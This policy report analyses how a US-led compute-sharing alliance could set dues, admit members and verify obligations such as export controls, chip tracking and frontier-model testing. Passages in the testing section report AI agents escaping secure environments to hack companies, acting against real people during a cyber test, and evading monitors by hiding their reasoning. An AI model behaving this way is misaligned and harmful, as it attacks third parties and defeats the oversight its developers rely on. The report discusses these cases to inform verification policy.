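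Observers have interpreted the early membership of Pax Silica in two ways. CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic policy, noted that France and Italy had no seats of their own despite their joint chipmaker, STMicroelectronics. Singapore and Israel had seats, although CEPA judged that neither controlled a significant chokepoint. It concluded that Washington valued political alignment above technological importance. The Atlantic Council instead described the members as a selective group of countries with important production, finance and supply-chain capabilities. Both accounts are consistent with a supplier pursuing its own advantage, because a loyal partner can be as valuable to it as a productive one. Neither gives a reason to expect that the supplier would choose the membership that best serves the average member.

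### Tolls and dues

Equal dues are fair only if members use the facility about equally. Suppose ten members share 100 units of computing time, which cost 100 in total. Nine of them use 5 units each and the tenth uses 55. Equal dues would charge every member 10. A toll of 1 per unit would charge the nine light users 5 each and the heavy user 55. The toll would also give the heavy user a reason to drop its least valuable work. Under equal dues, an extra unit costs the user nothing, so members will run calculations of almost no value while others wait.

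In the model, each member's toll should equal the total loss it causes through crowding. In the first worked example, each of the ten members imposes a loss of 1 on every member, including itself, so each pays 10. These tolls raise 100, exactly what the facility costs. The five-member example gives the same total, with each member paying 20. A club of the right size can therefore cover its costs with crowding tolls alone. If only five states used the first facility, tolls would raise 25 and dues would have to supply the other 75. If twenty used it, tolls would raise 400, and the members could spend the surplus on more capacity.

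Buchanan lost confidence in congestion tolls. Marciano's *James Buchanan* (2021), a history based partly on Buchanan's papers, reports that he first wanted drivers to pay a fixed fee plus a charge based on the congestion they caused. By 1964 he thought it was impossible to measure the cost of that congestion. He came to prefer that members split the common cost, in shares that could differ according to what each was willing to pay.

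An alliance could meter each member's use of computing power, as cloud companies already do with their customers. It would then have less need for the dues or taxes that Buchanan argued for, in *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?*, where charging for each use would cost too much. Market prices also give a rough value for the computing time a member uses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A state that used a tenth of that capacity for free would be taking computing time worth almost $20 million a month from the other members.

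If the toll were the full market price, a state could rent chips from a cloud company for the same money, so membership would have to offer something else, such as a guaranteed place in the queue. A discount would make membership more attractive but would also encourage waste. One compromise would be to give each member a fixed allowance at a low price and charge the market rate beyond it. If members could sell unused hours, using even a cheap hour would mean giving up the money from selling it.

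Members might prefer to keep separate national clusters and lend each other computing time when demand peaks. *Sharing among Clubs* (1992) models two clubs that do this. Each is tempted to build too little and rely on the other, which the article calls easy riding. A toll on borrowed capacity discourages this but also leads to too little sharing. The distortion is smaller when the club pays the toll than when its individual members do. For a compute alliance, this suggests billing the borrowing government rather than the laboratory that runs the calculation.

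Dues are a better way to fund safety research and testing than a charge per use. One more reader costs almost nothing, so charging for each use would keep some people from reading the research without saving anyone money. But it is hard to get states to pay when they can read the results anyway. Marciano reports that Buchanan expected voluntary contributions to work better in small groups, where each person's conduct can influence the others, than in large ones. A few rich members might therefore agree to fund research that everyone could use, especially if their own companies would cause the worst accidents.

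### Admitting the most willing states first

A club can start small even if it is meant to become large. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), observed that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers hope to include. Their explanation is that founders can secure deeper cooperation by starting with the states that want it most and adding others in order of willingness. If all the states negotiate the initial rules, the reluctant ones can weaken them.

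How much an alliance achieves by starting small depends on how it votes. In a simple example, nine states want safety rules of different strictness, from 1 for the most reluctant to 9 for the keenest. If all nine start the alliance and decide by majority, they will settle on 5, the preference of the state in the middle. If only the three keenest start it, they will choose 8. But once they have admitted the other six, a majority can bring the rules back down to 5. Starting small then leads to some years of stricter rules but no lasting change, unless the newcomers' preferences have shifted or the founders stop admitting states before all six have joined.

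If decisions must be unanimous, the order in which states join matters a great deal. Nine founders could agree on nothing stricter than 1, but the three keenest states, founding the club alone, could agree on 7, require every newcomer to accept it, and block any later vote to lower it. This works only if membership is valuable enough that a state preferring 1 would accept 7.

Unanimity protects the founders' original rules, but it also gives every newcomer a veto over new ones, which is a serious drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI. If a new kind of model created a danger that the founders did not foresee, the most reluctant member could block any response, however strict the original rules were. An alliance that admitted states in sequence would therefore need a way to update its technical standards without everyone's agreement, and newcomers would have to accept that procedure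 when they joined.

The argument for admitting members in sequence is also weaker for denying chips to adversaries than for safety rules. A few keen states can usefully test their own models while others hold back, but they cannot keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China if the Netherlands, the only source of the most advanced lithography machines, has not yet joined. Supplier states therefore have to take part from the start, even if they are lukewarm about safety. The founders could give the two parts of the agreement different memberships, or let some members accept stricter safety rules than others. A reluctant supplier would then have less reason to weaken the rules for everybody.

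Willingness is also hard to observe. A government that wants chips has an incentive to sound enthusiastic about safety, so the founders would do better to rank candidates by the laws they have passed and the inspections they have allowed than by their declarations.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) accepts that a club of aligned countries makes decisions more easily but warns that other countries may be harder to recruit later. They will have had no part in writing the rules, and they may already have joined another group. One alternative is China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promises membership open to all. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this promise with Western groupings that accept fewer members to stay cohesive.

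The alliance's founders could reduce this risk by publishing their entry terms at the start and sharing test methods with states that have not yet qualified. Those states would know what they had to do to join, and would already be using the alliance's methods when they applied.

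## What would persuade a state to join?

A state gains by joining a compute-sharing alliance if membership, after all its costs, is worth more than the state's outside option, the best result it can get without joining. In symbols:

V − D − S > O

V is the value of membership, D is the dues, S is the cost of the safety obligations and other rules, and O is the value of the outside option. Suppose membership would bring a state benefits worth 100 a year, in any currency, while dues would cost it 20 and the rules 30. Its net benefit from joining would be 50. If it could get 60 by renting computing power and running free Chinese models, it would stay out.

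The founders could persuade this state to join by adding more than 10 to the benefits, or by taking more than 10 off the dues or the burden of the rules. They could also reduce the value of its outside option to below 50 by refusing to sell chips to non-members. Adding benefits would use up chips or money, while refusing sales would lose the suppliers revenue and goodwill.

### Penalties for staying out

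The economist William Nordhaus studied what happens when a club penalizes non-members. In climate policy, each country pays for its own emission cuts while the whole world benefits, so each would rather leave the cutting to others. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed that members set a minimum price on each ton of carbon dioxide and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which does whatever is best for its own economy. He ran 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 percent. For each version he looked for a stable coalition, one in which no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

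In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the coalition at any carbon price without a tariff. When he started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no tariff, the coalition collapsed every time. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough to bring in every region.

Nordhaus illustrates this with the choice the United States would face if other rich countries had already joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

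| US decision | Climate costs and benefits | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no tariff | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, no tariff | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, 4 percent tariff | −1.2 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out, 4 percent tariff | 7.0 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out, but with it, the country is $44.1 billion better off joining. Much of that $44.1 billion comes from tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and it would shrink as they joined. But the $15.6 billion penalty for staying out is enough by itself to make joining the better choice.

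The tariff worked less well when the club demanded a higher carbon price. With a target of $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. At mid-range tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower than with a $50 target, because cutting emissions had become so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. An alliance that demanded very costly safety measures in return for chips could likewise end up with less safety than one that asked for moderate measures.

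Denying chips to outsiders, like Nordhaus's tariff, penalizes free-riding. A country outside a climate agreement still benefits from other countries' emission cuts, and a country that ignores AI safety rules still gets some protection from other countries' testing. A tariff also raises money for the countries that impose it. Refusing to sell chips similarly benefits members during a shortage, because they can buy what outsiders cannot, but in a glut the supplier just loses a sale.

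Other parts of the model fit chips less well. A tariff on all imports hurts every trading nation, but losing access to advanced chips hurts only states that would have bought many. Nordhaus let each region choose only whether to join a single club, whereas China now offers a rival organisation. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. According to *India Joins Pax Silica* in India's World, China has already suspended rare-earth exports in response to American tariffs, and supply interruptions hit Indian carmakers and electronics firms too.

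Nordhaus also excluded payments between members, because they can make a coalition unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on. Founders would invite this kind of bargaining if they negotiated a separate package to win over each state.

### Why states have joined other organisations

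Governments also join organisations because of who the other members are. Davis (2023), in *Discriminatory Clubs*, uses data on the membership rules of more than 300 international organisations and compares such organisations to social clubs that favour friends and exclude rivals.

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, measured this effect in 231 economic organisations from 1949 to 2014. Each of their 570,695 observations records whether one state belonged to one organisation in one year. They left out organisations that admit any applicant, and did not count a state as a potential member of a regional body outside its region. They used logistic regression, a method for modelling the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the effect of military alliances while holding trade, income, democracy and other factors constant.

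Davis and Pratt found that a state allied with 42 percent of an organisation's members was about six percentage points more likely to belong than a state allied with 15 percent. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy added 12 points. When they compared geopolitics and trade as explanations for membership, they attributed 44 percent of the observations to geopolitical alignment and 56 percent to economic ties. The geopolitical share was only about 30 percent for democracies, so a democratic alliance would probably still have to offer its members material gains.

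These figures do not prove that alliances cause states to join. Stone (2023), in a review of *Discriminatory Clubs*, points out that most of the data show when a state became a member but not whether others applied and failed. This makes it hard to separate a state's wish to join from the members' willingness to admit it. Stone adds that shared values could explain some of what looks like shared security interests. The 44 percent figure also counts each year of continued membership, so it describes who belongs to organisations better than individual decisions to join.

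The effect of alliances was more than twice as large in security organisations as in economic ones, and smallest in environmental ones. Davis and Pratt suggest that environmental bodies have fewer favours to give allies because they mainly restrict what members may do. A compute alliance would resemble a security organisation when it allocated chips and an environmental one when it enforced safety rules.

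American allies might need little persuasion to join, but they might also expect easy terms. Davis (2025), in *Who Joins the Club?*, finds that allies enter organisations faster and with fewer conditions. The United States, for example, helped Japan join the postwar trade regime without requiring it to remove substantial trade barriers. South Korea sought membership of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, for prestige and cheaper foreign borrowing. Washington supported its entry even though the country was reluctant to liberalise its financial markets. Davis warns against expecting much reform from states that join mainly for status. Alliances mattered less in organisations with stringent admission procedures, which is a reason for a compute alliance to adopt such procedures.

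### What a year is worth

Speed is one benefit an alliance could offer. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $550 million, about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared delays with other setbacks.

| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
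| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Loss of US state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60 percent passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Faster permits can attract investors as effectively as large subsidies. India offers foreign data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible 100-megawatt centre more than half a billion dollars. Finishing the centre a year sooner would be worth about as much to its owner, without the lost tax revenue. In the model, India would rise from fifth to second of ten countries if its projects took a year less.

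An alliance could provide only part of this speed. The worst delays come from connecting to the electricity grid, which national and local authorities control. But members could promise each other faster chip licences and faster security reviews of foreign investments. Because chips usually arrive near the end of construction, a late licence can leave an expensive building idle. Avoiding three months of such delay at ten 100-megawatt centres would be worth about $1.8 billion.

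Customers may be even more valuable than speed. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a centre's lifetime value by about 8.5 percent, or $850 million. Members could therefore make a new site more attractive by committing to buy computing time there. The estimates rely mainly on public data and many debatable assumptions, so the ranking of these benefits is more reliable than the exact amounts.

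These sums also go to the owner of the data centre. If an American cloud company builds one in Norway, Norway gets tax revenue, some jobs and more influence over the operator, but the company keeps most of the profit. A government deciding whether to join should count only its own country's share.

### Four applicants

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three kinds of benefits that leading AI states could share: resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and expertise; access to finished systems; and part of the profits or tax revenue from AI. Different states would want different combinations.

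| Applicant | What it could contribute | What it would want | Main cost of joining | Outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment | A say in export rules | Lost sales to China | Buy chips and bargain with Washington directly |
| Norway or Canada | Electricity, sites, capital | Customers and reserved computing time | Electricity and land | Host cloud companies without joining |
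| India | A large market and skilled engineers | Investment, technology and influence | Less freedom in foreign policy | Tax incentives and a mix of suppliers |
| Low-income state | Support for common rules | Model access, money and digital infrastructure | Dependence on the alliance | Commercial apps and free models |

An offer of more chips would probably not persuade the Netherlands to join, since it was already in the diffusion rule's favoured group. Electricity is a tighter constraint, because new Dutch data centres can wait up to ten years for a grid connection. An alliance would help the Netherlands more by reserving computing time for it in a country with spare power.

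The Dutch government also has more to offer than most applicants, since no other country can replace ASML's most advanced machines. But it could not sell them freely even outside the alliance, because American export rules already apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes. A vote on those rules could therefore be worth more to the Dutch than any allocation of chips. The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 without signing, according to India's World, and the declaration offered no vote.

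Canada also attended without signing. It has abundant hydroelectric power, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, has advocated coalitions of middle powers. Norway, like its Nordic neighbors, offers developers lightly taxed electricity, quick permits and grid investment. Neither country needs an alliance to find tenants. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power to run a chip would find demand for it, whatever the electricity cost.

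Money would not attract Norway much either, because its government pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The alliance would need to offer something a cloud company would not, such as a guaranteed share of the computing time at every centre in the host country. In return, the host could promise not to cut off other members' access in a dispute. That promise would be valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a country with even a few percent of the world's computing power could do real damage by withdrawing it.

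India has been much readier to sign. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit*. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration on technology supply chains with the United States and eight other countries, as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the November text promises India no investment and no automatic access to controlled technology. These signatures show that India wants to take part while the terms are light, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept binding rules.

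India would worry most about losing its freedom to deal with everyone. India's World warns that the coalition could impose export controls or conditions on sharing technology that strain India's relations with non-members. It adds that India could remain stuck in lower-value work such as packaging and assembling chips. India would therefore have reason to ask for investment in research and manufacturing as well as permission to buy.

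States would have less reason to join an alliance that demanded exclusive loyalty. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Brookings, the draft said that Pax Silica signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Kazakhstan had signed Pax Silica and joined China's rival organisation. Under such a rule, a state in its position would have to weigh the gain from joining against the loss of its other memberships.

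A low-income state with no frontier developers could easily accept many safety rules, because it would have few companies to regulate. But it might lack the electricity, internet connections and skilled staff to use advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues consider funding for basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development a promising, low-risk place to start. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries from his climate club's obligations until their incomes rose, and a compute alliance could waive their dues in the same way.

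Such a state has increasingly good alternatives to joining. People in most countries can already use the main American chatbots, and local firms can adapt Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Low-income governments can also take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN members agreed to set up under the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. A recipient would have less reason to fear this if the alliance published its conditions and committed funding for several years at a time.

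### Buying without joining

Any of these states could skip the alliance and buy computing power from a cloud company. For ordinary office work or university research, this is a strong argument against joining, because a customer can choose among providers, pay only for what it uses and avoid new obligations. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for middle powers: using AI from several countries, specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and sharing sovereignty with other states.

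A commercial contract cannot stop a government from overriding the provider. In June 2026, a government order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Owning the hardware gives only partial protection. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, but Brookings notes that it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

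Membership could serve as insurance against losing access to computing power. Suppose a state rents computing time worth $20 million a month and has a 5 percent chance each year of losing it for six months. Its expected loss is $6 million a year. If membership reduced the chance to 1 percent, the expected loss would fall to $1.2 million, so the protection would be worth $4.8 million a year. The protection would be worth more to a hospital network or an army, for which an interruption would cost far more than the rent.

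Pax Silica did not provide this insurance, and its signatories lost access to Anthropic's models in June along with everyone else. Unless a new alliance limited Washington's power to cut off members, they could not count on the protection their dues paid for.

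## What safety obligations could members accept, and how could they be checked?

A state deciding whether to join must weigh the burden of the alliance's rules, and existing members must decide whether its promise to obey them justifies sharing scarce chips. Both decisions depend on what inspectors could check. The main proposals contain five obligations: matching export controls, securing chips and model weights, testing frontier models before release, reporting incidents, and refusing to use AI for repression. Inspectors can count chips fairly easily. They would find it harder to judge whether a safety test was thorough, and harder still to learn what an intelligence agency does with AI.

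### Matching export controls

A member would restrict sales of the same goods to the same buyers as its partners do, and prosecute firms that evade the rules. Amodei wants allies to consider laws like the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Both bills are now before the US Congress.

Supplier states would bear most of the cost. The Netherlands would lose sales to China, while a country that makes neither chips nor equipment would mainly need a licensing office, which could be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a new set of American chip controls would require ten more officials and cost $12 million through 2031.

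An inspector could compare a member's laws with the alliance's list, then check a sample of licences against customs and company records. Smugglers leave fewer records, so the alliance would also need informants. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers for credible information on illegal exports (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The bill then went to the House. The alliance could offer the same reward to employees in every member state.

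### Securing chips and model weights

A member would have to keep chips from being diverted and model weights from being stolen. The usual measure of weight security is a scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. It ranks a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
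| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

No company had reached security level 3 by September 2024, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield expects companies to need help from their country's intelligence services to reach levels 4 and 5. An American company with a site in India might therefore have to let Indian intelligence officers examine its defences, which neither the company nor the US government would readily accept.

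Inspectors could examine access logs and staff vetting, count the copies of a model, and hire specialists to try to break in. They could confirm with some confidence that a site meets level 3. At level 5 they would have to rely on judgement, because a site that has never detected a top-priority attack may have defeated one, missed one or never faced one. The alliance could limit the expense by requiring the higher levels only where frontier weights are held, since a data centre that runs weather forecasts, for example, needs good locks and an accurate inventory.

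### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would make chip sales depend on regulation. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. The agreement would develop in four phases.

Governments would begin by giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique identity and keeping a registry of who owns it, from manufacture to disposal. Producers and dealers would report every transfer. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

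The second phase adds a chain of custody, which makes the latest registered holder answerable for each chip. If a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre turned up in China, that holder would have to explain how it got there. Auditors would also visit a random selection of factories, dealers and data centres. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that random checks would probably reveal a diversion on that scale, so auditors would not need to check every chip.

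In the third phase, manufacturers would build controls into the chips. One would verify a chip's location. Another would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that a buyer cannot link them into a large training cluster. A third, remote enforcement, would slow or stop a chip unless it kept receiving a signed certificate, so whoever issues the certificates could switch off a partner's data centre. A fourth, multiparty control, would prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had approved it, which could give that partner a veto of its own.

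In the final phase, members would sell large quantities of chips only to states whose AI regulation met the standards of an international agency. A state that failed to meet them could regain access by fixing its rules.

Belfield acknowledges that such a system would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it, as some states resent the nuclear treaty. The first three phases improve export controls even without the fourth, so a supplier could stop after the third, with better tracking of its partners' chips and no agreement on safety. Inspections could also be slow to start. The International Atomic Energy Agency was thirteen years old before its members settled on a model inspection agreement, and AI chips would go through several generations in that time.

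### Chip-location checks and the Chip Security Act

In the most developed location check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known site sends a message to a chip and times the reply, which includes cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

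Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Beijing is about 4,300 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least about 43 milliseconds. A late reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion also causes delays. The method also works badly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a reply fast enough to come from Hanoi might come from China instead.

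Nvidia has built location verification software for its chips as an optional update, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. A smuggler would not install an optional update, so the check is useful only if someone requires it and investigates chips that stop reporting their location.

The Chip Security Act would create such a requirement in American law. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad. The department could choose on-site audits, written attestations from a trusted operator, location pings or another reliable method, and could vary the choice by region and company. It could also keep a record of each chip's location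 and user. The text does not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes, so it covers much of Belfield's first two phases and only the mildest part of the third.

The same text calls for the department to assess whether it could relax export controls for countries whose chips carry these mechanisms. This would be a first step towards rewarding foreign governments for good security, although it does not guarantee them any reward.

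The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so that account relies on Foster's memory of the conversations.

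The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the mechanism. It compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with a built-in government backdoor. A researcher found a serious flaw in that chip in 1994. A ping that reports only identity and delay exposes far less than a decryption key. The comparison applies better to remote enforcement, because an attacker who took control of it might shut down every chip in a country.

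*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, identifies a simpler weakness. The bill allows "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random, so an operator could hide violations before the auditors arrived. The bill also makes the chip record optional.

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the measures needed before inclusion.

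### Testing frontier models

Under Belfield's plan for domestic regulation, a developer would notify its government before starting a frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Regulators could eventually refuse permission to train the model, or block its release until independent tests satisfied them. Amodei would let either a public agency or licensed private firms do the testing.

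A member with no frontier developers could accept all this with almost no burden. In other member countries, developers would face delays and have to show outsiders their most valuable product, and the government would need expert testers and a secure place for them to work. Even a well-funded tester can make mistakes. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. Members would do better to share a few good testing centres than to build one each.

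An inspector could confirm that a developer gave notice, that independent testers had proper access, and that the released model was the one they had tested. But testing before release can come too late, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Members would therefore need to test a powerful model before its developer used it widely in-house.

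Members would also have to agree on which models to test. Belfield would start with those trained on at least 10^26 operations and raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable each year. A rising threshold could therefore exempt models just as they became dangerous. The alliance could use training computation to decide which developers must give notice, and test results to decide which models to restrict.

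Any fixed test is likely to become less reliable over time. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated test environments also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

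The treaty should name the dangers that a developer must rule out and let a technical body revise the tests about every six months. If the entry terms instead required a developer to show that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of its attempted sabotage, a later model might pass because it had stopped writing its plans down. A pass should also expire, so that an old certificate does not protect a model that would fail newer tests.

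### Reporting incidents

Each member would require developers to report serious accidents, thefts and misuse to a national authority, which would inform the other members. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. An alliance could adopt similar deadlines, but it would need to accept later corrections because first reports may be incomplete. For example, new details of the OpenAI agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face were still emerging in August.

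Reporting takes little staff time, but it can damage a company's reputation and expose weaknesses to attackers. Members could share technical details confidentially before publishing a summary.

Inspectors can easily see whether an incident report arrived on time, but a lack of reports is hard to interpret, because the country may have safe companies, poor monitoring or a habit of concealment. Inspectors could compare reports with developers' logs, victims' accounts and employees' complaints. The alliance should punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself, or members will learn to hide incidents.

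### Barring AI-enabled repression

Amodei wants coalition members to adopt safeguards against governments misusing AI. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior commanders, and governments could not use them inside their own countries. Government agencies could no longer buy personal data from companies for bulk analysis. Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

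These rules would cost little money, but they would take away tools that police and intelligence agencies want. O'Keefe warns that states may find it harder to regulate their own AI development than that of private firms. Inspectors could read statutes, court decisions and purchasing contracts, and interview journalists and defence lawyers, but they would rarely see classified programmes. Specific bans, such as one on buying location data in bulk, would therefore be easier to apply than a general promise not to repress anyone.

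### What the main supplier requires at home

The EU already enforces some of these obligations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

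The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government about the largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the proposals has passed. The White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott and colleagues, so allies could not copy it.

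Washington could end up asking allies for more than it requires at home. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, so a registry based on it would track the allies' chips but omit those in the United States, which are most of the world's. American agencies may still buy personal data for bulk analysis, so the United States would fail one of Amodei's tests.

The United States could remove much of this objection without waiting for a general AI law. It could place the data centres that serve alliance members under the same inspections, and require the centres' operators by contract to test models and report incidents. Such contracts would not cover laboratories that refused to take part, so binding every American developer would require legislation.

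### Deep obligations or wide membership

Scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states mostly keep their treaties. They blamed most breaches on unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and recommended helping states comply rather than punishing them. In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states often comply because treaties require little of them. They argued that deeper agreements, meaning those that make states depart further from what they would have done anyway, need stronger enforcement.

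A self-interested member will keep a rule if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would save by cheating. Suppose membership is worth 100 a year, and a member caught cheating loses one year of it. If a moderate testing rule costs 10 a year, inspectors need to catch just over 10 percent of cheats. If a strict rule costs 60, they need to catch more than 60 percent. If a rule costs more than 100, even perfect inspection won't deter cheating without a larger penalty.

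Scher and colleagues propose a demanding agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the creation of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, prohibit collections of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities, and at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect many universities and small companies. The plan aims for worldwide membership, but it relies on governments coming to fear extinction and on sanctions against those that do not. An alliance whose main penalty is a delayed chip order could not enforce such strict rules.

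If every member must accept the same rule, admitting reluctant states usually means weakening it. Michael Gilligan challenged this conclusion in a 2004 article, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* His model shows that the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules comes from requiring a uniform policy. If each member can commit to a different level, a reluctant state can join with a modest promise while more willing members keep their stricter rules.

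Gilligan's answer works for model testing, because Britain's tests remain useful even if Kenya does fewer. It works poorly for export controls, because smugglers look for the member with the weakest controls, and one lax state can undo the work of the others. The alliance should therefore require every member to account for its chips and adopt matching export controls, but increase testing duties with the size of a member's AI industry.

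### A draft schedule for an applicant with 100,000 chips

An applicant with 100,000 advanced chips would have enough for serious frontier work. The limits here are illustrative, and negotiators would have to adjust them.

| Obligation | What the applicant files | What inspectors check | How often | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Laws, licence decisions and prosecutions | A sample of licences against customs and company records | Yearly | 90 days to correct; then loss of licence exemptions |
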